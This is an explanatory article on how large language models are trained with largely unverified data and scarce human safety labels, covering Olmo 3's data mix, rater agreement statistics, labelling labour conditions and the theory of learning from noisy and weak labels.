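# Training large language models on mostly unverified data with few human safety labels

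## How language models are trained and where human judgment enters

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To train one, developers start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and change them in small steps until the network's predictions fit a very large collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and nobody has checked whether it is true, harmless or written by the person whose name is on it. Unverified data includes such text and any labels that nobody has checked.

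People judge only a small part of what goes into a model and what comes out of it. A safety label is a judgment about harm. It marks a text, request or reply as harmful or harmless, or marks one of two replies as safer. Careful human labels are slow and expensive to make, so developers supplement them with labels from rules, classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) and other language models. The automated labels cost little but are sometimes wrong.

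Language models are trained in two stages, pretraining and then post-training. Pretraining takes most of the computing, and the model learns to predict the next fragment of text by doing so trillions of times. Post-training uses much smaller sets of example conversations, comparisons and scores to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Human judgment enters mainly in post-training, though even there it plays a smaller part than one might expect.

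### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program cuts every document into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next-token loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a document of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

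where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the total.

Suppose the words "the capital of Australia is" occur a hundred times in the training text, followed eighty times by "Canberra" and twenty times by "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 0.93. A model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.50, and no other split does better. So training moves the model away from near-certainty about Canberra and toward predicting the wrong answer as often as people write it.

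The formula has no term for truth or harm. Instructions for making a poison are a string of tokens to predict, just as a cake recipe is. Context partly makes up for this. If "Sydney" is given as Australia's capital mostly in joke threads, the model can learn to continue joke threads with "Sydney" and encyclopedia articles with "Canberra", though it is imitating text in both cases. This is one reason a model trained on a good deal of nonsense can still answer most questions correctly.

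### From text predictor to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a reply they would like the model to give, called a demonstration, and continue training with the same next-token loss. A person or another model may have written the demonstration. The loss is the same either way and trains the model to imitate the text, so if a demonstration explains how to pick a neighbour's lock, the model learns to explain it.

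Comparing two replies is quicker than writing a good one. A preference pair consists of two replies to one prompt, with a label for the better. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people supply these labels and developers use them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians worked out in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. Writing r(x, A) for the score of reply A to prompt x,

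P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, and that difference can reflect mistaken labels as well as real preferences. Suppose labellers pick the cautious reply 73 times in 100 on a certain kind of request. The reward model will learn to score the cautious reply about 1 point higher. The replies may be nearly equally good and tastes differ, or the cautious reply may be plainly better and a quarter of the labellers clicked through too fast. The model learns the same gap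 in both cases because the formula has no term for how careful the labellers were.

Next, the model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high-scoring ones. A reward model is least trustworthy on text unlike the text it learned from, so developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

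KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. With β at 0.1, a reply has to score 0.3 higher than an alternative for the odds of the model producing it rather than the alternative to rise twentyfold.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a reply by dividing the trained model's probability for that reply by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by β. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model directly on each preference pair, which raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to that of the rejected one.

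The reward can also come from a program or a language model. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the model's answer with the known one. For open-ended conversation, developers often use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. Its verdicts are called AI feedback when developers train on them.

### The proportions in one documented model

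Commercial developers rarely publish what they trained on, so the proportions have to come from an open project. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and release the data for every stage of training. They also class Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open. The developers of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 released the models but not the training data. The Olmo 3 models are modest-sized research models, and a company with a large labelling budget may well put more human judgment into post-training than went into Olmo 3.

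The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents (training of the larger model stopped at 5.5 trillion). Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Reading the mix at 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 37,000 years. Instead of human readers, the developers used rules, duplicate removal and small classifiers to cut 252.6 billion crawled web documents to the 3.15 billion in the mix. Two shorter stages follow before post-training, the first on 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents.

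The developers sorted the post-training prompts by category. The safety category consists of three collections. In the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning, these collections contribute 10,957 examples from CoCoNot, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 49,965 from WildJailbreak. Olmo 3 Think, which does write out its reasoning, has its own mixture.

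| Stage | All examples or prompts | Marked as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference pairs | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 0 | 0% |
| Think (7 billion), supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Think, preference pairs | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 0 | 0% |

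That makes one safety demonstration for Instruct per 35,000 pretraining documents. Adding the fine-tuning and preference counts would overstate the number of distinct prompts, because the developers drew most of the preference prompts from the fine-tuning pool.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on the Instruct mixture and reprinted its composition with the same figures. Their text mentions 150,000 safety examples for fine-tuning, but the table's rows add up to 110,295. It also gives the number of preference pairs as 270,000 in one place and 150,000 in another. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the amount of preference data from run to run, so a final run may have used fewer pairs than the table lists, but the row counts are still the firmest figures available. In the rerun by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, two passes over the fine-tuning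 conversations, plus some multiple-choice questions, came to about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

The safety counts don't show how many examples humans labelled. For Think, the developers used DeepSeek R1 to write the replies to the safety prompts. For Instruct, they built on an older mixture and replaced completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with completions from GPT-4.1. Models wrote both replies in each preference pair, and the developers used either a rule of thumb or a judge model to pick the better one. The composition table lists each safety collection's name, size and reference, but not who decided that a prompt was harmful. Instruct's fine-tuning data therefore contains at most 110,295 human-labelled safety examples, and possibly far fewer.

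The reinforcement learning stage has no safety category, but its general chat prompts may include some safety prompts, because the developers sampled part of them from Tülu 3, an earlier training mixture that contains such prompts. The rewards come from programs that check mathematics, code and compliance with formatting instructions, and from a judge model, Qwen3 32B, that scores general chat between 0 and 1. The developers also dropped the penalty for drift. They say that dropping it is now common practice and did not damage training in their case.

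At several points, a handful of people made a judgment that then governed thousands or millions of items they never saw. To keep private information out of the PDFs, human annotators worked out which types of document are not meant for the public (bank statements, for example, but not conference papers), and two Gemma 3 models then helped apply the scheme to a pool of 156 million files. Staff also capped the share of preference prompts drawn from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, at 35%. Ettinger and colleagues imply in a footnote that they chose to do so after reading WildChat prompts for a month. Finally, the team put its own questions to candidate models in what it calls vibe tests and used its impressions to help choose which one to release.

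One explanation for why so little post-training data can change a model so much is that pretraining has already put most of the ability in place. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured this as the length of the shortest program they could find that brings a given model to a given score on a task, counting any examples or extra parameters the program needs. For pretrained models, including Olmo 3, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong scores on some tasks, but the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training made the program needed for the same score much shorter. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so applying the result to refusing harmful requests is an extrapolation. If it does apply, a few wrong labels can change a model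 as much as a few right ones.

### Three things that can go unchecked

"Unverified" can describe the source text, the labels or the finished model's behaviour, and checking one does little to verify the others.

The most obvious unverified data is the source text, several trillion tokens of web pages that may be false, malicious or machine-written. Its flaws matter more because post-training does not seem to simply overwrite what models learn from it. When Tice and colleagues gave identical post-training to models pretrained on different text, the differences in behaviour caused by that text remained.

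A dataset could contain only harmless, accurate sentences and still have the wrong labels. In many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, for instance, the label records only which of two models wrote the reply, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. That assumption is reasonable on average, but nobody has checked the individual pairs, which may matter more when they concern safety.

Even when people have checked every text and every label, a model's behaviour can go unchecked, because training has effects that the labels don't specify. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 on the developers' safety benchmarks after fine-tuning and 88.9 after preference training, although a tenth of the preference prompts were safety prompts. That drop may be partly noise. The Think model of the same size changed more, from 68.8 after its first 750 steps of reinforcement learning to 83.6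 after 2,300 steps, although the prompts included no safety category. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by counting safety labels, so such effects have to be measured. The benchmarks also cover only the harms their makers thought of. Tice and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's safety data deals largely with misuse and toxic content, whereas their own tests concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI system.

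### How labels go wrong

A gold label is a careful human judgment used as the standard for checking other labels, like the grade a chief examiner gives a school exam paper after reading it twice. A weak label takes little effort to produce and is known to be wrong some of the time, like the grade pupils give when they swap papers and mark each other's. It can come from a rule, a classifier, a less capable model or a person in a hurry. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. If the chief examiner checks 200 of the swapped papers and finds 14 with the wrong grade, the noise rate is 7%.

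Random error is unrelated to what is in the exam paper. A tired pupil adding up the marks will sometimes go too high and sometimes too low, and over a whole year group the slips roughly cancel. Systematic error recurs on the same kind of paper. A marker who takes untidy handwriting for ignorance will mark down every untidy paper, and giving him another thousand to mark won't correct the fault. In safety labelling, a rule that flags every text containing the word "kill" makes a systematic error, because it will always flag a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process.

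The noise rate does not show whether labeling errors are scattered or concentrated. If seven labels in a hundred are wrong, the errors may be spread over all kinds of requests, or they may all be on medical questions. In the second case, a model trained on the labels can learn to handle medical questions badly and everything else well. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the labels with gold labels and looking at where the mistakes fall. Gold labels can also be wrong, which distorts the measured noise rate. An annotator who makes the same mistake as the gold label is counted as right, which lowers the rate, while one who labels the example correctly is counted as wrong, which raises it.

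## How human safety labels are made and how reliable they are

The instructions raters receive can determine how they label a text for safety. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Suppose a user asks how many sleeping pills are too many, and one reply gives a number while the other gives a warning and a helpline. A careful rater following these instructions could have preferred the first reply when labelling training data and the second when judging the finished model.

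### From guideline to dataset

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to label data for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked model replies and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for people whose flags and rankings matched its researchers' own at least 75% of the time, so the test favoured people who already tended to agree with the researchers.

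A rater who opened the sleeping-pill prompt would score each reply from 1 to 7 and then answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had asked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but it dropped that question because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the text. Finally, the rater would rank between four and nine replies from best to worst, and a program would split the ranking into preference pairs, producing 36 pairs from nine replies.

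Raters could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Labels got little checking after that because, to save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor each. The training data therefore didn't show whether a second person would have agreed with those labels.

Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it let crowdworkers chat with a model and apply their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. When the company first reviewed its workforce, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. To collect safety labels, Anthropic asked workers to try to provoke harmful replies from the model and then pick the more harmful of two replies. In early trials, workers had to pick the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm, and the confusion often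 led to errors. Anthropic chose its regular workers by how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter workers by label quality.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and recorded how much better the chosen one was. In the safety task they also recorded whether each reply was safe. Meta left out every pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer replies. In the remaining pairs, only the chosen reply was safe in 18%, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Leaving those pairs out made the data more consistent but removed the evidence of how often raters' preferences went against the safety guideline.

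| Project | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 prompts | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 72.6% between raters |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | none | about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | about 63% between researchers and raters |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 for helpfulness and safety together | higher when the replies clearly differed |

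These percentages measure different things. OpenAI's covers all kinds of requests, few of them about safety. A second group of its contractors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3%). Anthropic's comes from a mix of about 320 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and its researchers suspected the sample was poor. Meta's safety reward model matched the rater's choice on 94.3% of the pairs where the rater had called one reply significantly better, but on only 55.3%, barely above chance, where the rater saw almost no difference or was unsure.

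*Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Its crowdworkers agreed on 66.5% of safety comparisons and 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons. When the developers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.7%. Two people may agree on which reply is safer and which is more helpful, but disagree about which quality matters more, so part of what looks like rater error comes from combining the two questions.

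The information for 2025 and 2026 is less complete. Olmo 3's composition table doesn't show who judged the prompts harmful, and details of OpenAI's current rating work became public through a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise a set of replies. Their instructions call for replies that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", and require them to escalate anything that raises a safety concern. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

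### Why there are so few

Labelling harmful text can hurt the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on about three dozen employees of the outsourcing firm Sama who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI used their labels to train a classifier that it later built into ChatGPT. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They called the counselling rare and unhelpful, whereas Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama stopped labelling text for OpenAI eight months early.

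Three workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. That leaves about two to four minutes per passage, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes just to read. Sama said the quota was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so a label cost 45 to 75 cents by the workers' figures and about $1.60 by Sama's. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. At 45 cents each, labeling all 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix once would cost about $1.4 billion.

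At Sama, more senior staff called quality analysts checked the labels. A second reader also costs money, and some cases need an answer from whoever wrote the guideline. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story that began with a rape and later made consent unclear, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

Expertise is harder to hire than time, because someone who can tell whether a chemistry answer would help a poisoner usually has better-paid work available. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who earned a median of $15 an hour. In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covers data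 work in general and relies on the workers' own accounts, so it does not measure how many safety labels are wrong, but the conditions it describes would produce wrong labels.

Serious harms are also rare in ordinary use. Only 6.9% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model were marked "sensitive content", a category broad enough to include political topics. If one conversation in a thousand contains a serious harm, a rater has to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100 examples. This is why Anthropic and Meta paid people to write hostile prompts, and why developers care so much about which items people label. However, examples collected from hostile prompts reflect what the paid writers thought to try.

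### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Rarity also distorts the usual measure of reliability. Two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they can recognise harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose Ann and Ben each label the same 100 conversations.

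| | Ben: safe | Ben: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: safe | 89 | 5 |
| Ann: unsafe | 5 | 1 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 conversations. Each calls 94% of conversations safe and 6% unsafe, so if they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. At least one annotator called 11 of the conversations unsafe, but both did so for only one. If half the conversations had been unsafe, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8.

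Ann and Ben could produce this table even if they were careful. Two raters who each get 95% of labels right, with independent errors, will produce almost exactly this table when 1% of the conversations are harmful. Each rater catches nearly every harmful conversation but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, which are 99 times as numerous, so about five flags in six are false alarms. A low kappa on rare harms therefore means that single flags are unreliable, even when the raters are good.

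Two people choosing between two replies would agree about 50% of the time by chance. With a correction for this, the 66.5% agreement on safety in *Safe RLHF* gives a kappa of about 0.33, and Anthropic's 63% gives about 0.26. Both are well above chance but far from a gold standard.

### Raters who disagree for a reason

Kappa treats every disagreement alike. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), a group mostly from Google, built the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* to find out whether disagreements about safety follow a pattern. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and had 123 US raters label every one. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and reported their gender,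 age group and race or ethnicity. The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings for each conversation.

Agreement did differ with raters' backgrounds, but the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the measure. By inter-rater reliability, the family of measures that includes kappa, Latine raters agreed among themselves significantly more than other groups did. By the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Each of these groups had only 13 to 25 people, so a few unusual raters could change a group's result. *PluriHarms* (2026) also criticizes DICES for using a sample of conversations balanced between safe and unsafe rather than cases likely to divide people. This criticism implies that raters would disagree more on harder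 material.

Demographic group is also only a rough guide to what a person believes. Research cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a rater's own habits or moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories. Data on habits and values is expensive to collect, so researchers often use demographics instead. The paper's own analysis found that culture matters even in DIVE and PRISM, two general safety datasets whose makers did not aim to provoke cultural disagreement.

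Disagreement among raters can be read as noise that better instructions and more votes would reduce, and there is good evidence for this reading. Researchers considered the work of about 15% of the DICES raters too poor to keep. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people compared summaries, single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the three had erred independently, the second figure would have been about 81%, so their disagreements with researchers overlapped more than chance would predict. Researchers agreed with one another on only 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them, so many of their disagreements were evidently slips or misunderstandings. However, summaries raise fewer moral questions than safety does, and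 people discussing a case may also defer to the most confident person.

On the other reading, the disagreement is a real difference in values, and a majority vote discards the minority's view. If one rater in five belongs to a group that a certain kind of joke demeans, and only that rater flags such jokes, the dataset records them as harmless with 80% agreement. Adding raters in the same proportions only makes the wrong label look more certain. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reviews research on this problem, including a 2023 argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters. OpenAI conceded the point for InstructGPT and suggested giving more weight to labellers from a group that the text particularly affects.

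Expert raters do not necessarily agree on safety labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements in mental-health safety testing to the frameworks and norms they work from rather than to demographic background. Experts who hold different views about how to respond to a person in crisis will still disagree however carefully they read a model's reply.

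Some disagreements between raters are mistakes and others are real differences of opinion, and a single round of labelling cannot separate them. Asking the same rater again a few weeks later would help, because people are more likely to repeat an opinion than a careless mistake. If the developer has a firm rule, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, a label that goes against it is an error in that dataset, even if the rater sincerely disagrees with the rule. If the guidelines leave the matter to taste, the label depends on whom the developer hired. InstructGPT's raters were mostly young English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and the resulting model learned both their tastes and their mistakes, including any preference they had for agreeable answers.

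### Raters who don't do the rating

All of this assumes that raters read the text and give their own opinion, but 404 Media reported in September 2026 that some do not. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

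The contractors who check other people's work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation that suggests AI use, and work done suspiciously quickly. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", told Cox that they sometimes chose a reply at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one.

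This is thin evidence of how common these behaviours are, because it comes from a few anonymous people and some documents and includes no measured error rate. One contractor's claim that "tons" have been caught is an impression, and people with grievances may be readier to talk to a reporter. The projects described were also mainly about the general quality of ChatGPT's replies. Still, the reported behaviours would affect a dataset differently. If one rater in 20 picks at random between two replies, about 2.5% of the labels will be wrong, since half the random picks are right by luck, and those errors largely cancel. A rater who deliberately picks the worse reply gets twice as many labels wrong as one who picks at random, and those errors are concentrated on pairs where the better reply is obvious. Raters who paste in a chatbot's opinion are harder to deal with, because many of them may be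 using the same chatbot. Its mistakes then recur on the same kinds of example, in data that the developer has paid for as human judgment, and adding a second rater doesn't help if that rater has asked the same chatbot.

### Correct labels that image size can predict

A dataset can mislead even when every rater is honest and every label is right. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits six benchmarks of situational safety, which test models that take both images and text on requests whose danger depends on the scene. For example, asking for the best camera settings for moving trains is harmless from a platform above the rail yard but dangerous from the middle of the track.

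In one of the test sets, the chat part of a benchmark called MSSBench, a rule based only on image size correctly predicted 82.3% of the 1,200 labels. The rule called a case unsafe if the longer side of its image was more than 640 pixels. It did as well as or better than six of the seven commercial models tested, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 88.4%, clearly beat it. The rule worked because the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where pictures tended to be larger.

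The audit does not show that the labels are wrong or that the models relied on image size. When Barrios and Barrios put all the images on a canvas of the same size, the two models best at ranking scenes by risk ranked them almost as well as before. In the other five benchmarks, rules based on the image file alone reached at most 58.2%, but some of those benchmarks had different shortcuts. In HoliSafe, the text of the request was often enough to identify the unsafe case, so a high score there may not reflect any understanding of the picture.

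A classifier trained on the MSSBench cases could learn to detect large images. It would score well on held-out cases from the same source, and training it on more labels collected in the same way would reinforce the error. Having a second person check each label would not reveal the problem, because the labels may all be correct. Barrios and Barrios found it by testing what else in the files predicted the label. They then released 88 pairs of cases with images matched for size, on which the 640-pixel rule is right exactly half the time.

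## When many noisy labels can stand in for a few good ones

A developer with 100,000 cheap safety labels, a fifth of them wrong, may be better off than one with 10,000 perfect labels, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. If they are random, a short formula gives the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label.

### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a labeller sorts texts into harmful and safe and picks the wrong class with probability e, whatever the text. A classifier that is truly wrong on a share R of the texts will disagree with a label either because the classifier is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

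measured error = R(1 − e) + (1 − R)e = e + (1 − 2e)R

As long as the noise rate e is below one half, measured error rises with true error. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of texts disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 10% disagrees with 26%. Both look poor, but the better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels on average.

The noise does make the better one harder to spot. A gap of 5 points has shrunk to 3, a factor of 1 − 2e, while the luck of the sample is about as large as before. Chance fluctuations fall only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. Turned round, n noisy labels are worth about

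n(1 − 2e)² clean labels.

| Noise rate | 100,000 labels count as |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81,000 |
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 0 |

The same factor appears in the error guarantee that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), where the part of the error due to limited data grows by 1/(1 − 2e). That guarantee covers the worst case, so noisy labels may be worth more than it implies. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (2018), Van Rooyen and Williamson looked for the penalty that no learning method can avoid, and could prove only a factor of 1 − 2e, not (1 − 2e)². By that factor, 100,000 noisy labels would be worth at most 60,000 clean ones at 20% noise and 20,000 at 40%. They don't know which of the two bounds is too loose.

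The argument also assumes that training minimises the number of mistakes, but in practice it minimises a smoother loss. According to *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), even mild random noise can leave a simple linear model little better than guessing. *Label Noise* (2024), however, proves that ignoring the noise is close to the best any method can do in the worst case, and reports a record score on an image benchmark from a linear classifier trained this way. That classifier used features that a network had learned without labels, which probably helped. A pretrained language model offers a similar advantage.

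### Correcting for lopsided errors

Safety labellers rarely miss harmful texts and flag safe ones at the same rate. Suppose a hurried rater passes 30% of harmful texts as safe but flags only 5% of safe ones. A result in Natarajan and colleagues' paper implies that the classifier that best fits these labels flags a text only when its true probability of harm is above 69%, instead of 50%. Collecting more labels with the same error rates brings the classifier closer to the 69% threshold, not the correct one.

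Their remedy is to change the loss. Write ρ(y) for the chance that a text truly in class y gets the other label, and loss(y) for the model's ordinary loss if y is the right answer. When the label is y, training uses

corrected loss = [(1 − ρ(other)) × loss(y) − ρ(y) × loss(other)] / (1 − ρ(harmful) − ρ(safe))

To see why this works, suppose a mistake has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and the model calls a harmful text harmful. The rater also labels it "harmful" 70% of the time, which gives a corrected loss of −0.30/0.65, or −0.46. The other 30% of the time, the rater labels it "safe" and the corrected loss is 0.70/0.65, or 1.08. The average is 0, the same as with a perfect label. If the model calls the text safe, the two corrected losses are 1.46 and −0.08, which average to 1. However, dividing by 0.65 magnifies chance fluctuations.

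Natarajan and colleagues got more than 88% accuracy on artificial data with overlapping classes and 40% of the labels flipped. Correcting for the noise matters less when both classes have the same noise rate. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that the correction then only rescales and shifts the count of mistakes, so the same classifier scores best with or without it.

The method needs both noise rates, and they must add up to less than 1. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need for these rates as the bottleneck in practice, since developers seldom know them. Natarajan and colleagues treated them as settings to tune. When a small gold sample is available, van Rooyen and Williamson suggest training one classifier for each plausible noise rate and keeping the one that best predicts the gold labels. Developers can also estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone,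 but only with extra assumptions about the data.

### A blind spot that more labels make worse

The exchange rate and the corrected loss both assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Van Rooyen and Williamson expressly exclude errors that depend on the text itself, which are the main concern in safety labelling.

Imagine a labeller who judges everything correctly except requests for help with secretly tracking a partner's phone, which he always passes as safe. If such requests make up 5% of the cases, his noise rate is 5%, and the table above would count 100,000 of his labels as 81,000 clean ones. But compare a perfect classifier with one that has copied his blind spot:

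| Classifier | True error | Measured error if 5% of labels are wrong at random | Measured error on this labeller's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Copies the blind spot | 5% | 9.5% | 0% |

When errors are random, the perfect classifier matches the labels better than any other, but it doesn't on this labeller's labels because it disagrees with him on every tracking request. A student trained on 100 of his labels has seen about five such requests and may not have learned the exception, so it might still refuse them by analogy with other kinds of stalking. A student trained on 100,000 labels has seen 5,000 of them, all marked safe.

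Fewer than half the labels can therefore be wrong within each kind of request that the model can tell apart. Here 5% of labels are wrong overall, but on tracking requests all of them are. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts a similar result for deliberate corruption. A learner can reach any accuracy when labels are corrupted at random at a rate below one half, but if an adversary chooses what to corrupt, the learner's error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. Our labeller means no harm, but his mistakes are concentrated on one kind of request, which is as bad for the learner as if an adversary had placed them there.

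### Combining rules without an answer key

One response is to use several labellers with different weaknesses. In weak supervision, these labellers are short programs. Ratner and colleagues published Snorkel, the best-known weak supervision system, in 2017. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) describes the steps.

First, experts write labelling rules. Each rule takes a text and either returns a label or abstains. A rule for film reviews might return "positive" if the text contains "good" and abstain otherwise. For safety, one rule could check for the names of explosives, another could check for threats, and a third could apply an old toxicity classifier.

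Next, a program called the label model estimates how accurate each rule is without seeing any correct answers. It relies on how often the rules agree. Suppose rules A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, equally often on both classes, and make their mistakes independently. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%. To work backwards, double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

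(2 × accuracy of A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so A is right 90% of the time, as it should be. Snorkel fits a statistical model to the whole pattern of agreement, but the information comes from the same place. The idea goes back at least to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated the error rates of human observers.

The label model then combines the outputs, giving more weight to the more accurate rules. If A returns "harmful" and B and C return "safe", a majority vote gives "safe", but weighting the three by their accuracy gives a 49% chance of harm. Developers then train an ordinary classifier on the combined labels. It can learn from words that appear in none of the rules, so it can also judge texts on which every rule abstained.

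The arithmetic in the second step gives wrong estimates when rules make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C use the same word list, so that they always agree, and both are right 70% of the time. A is still independent and right 90% of the time, so it agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The same calculation now estimates A's accuracy at 66% and that of B and C at 100%, so the label model would ignore A, the best rule, and use the labels from B and C.

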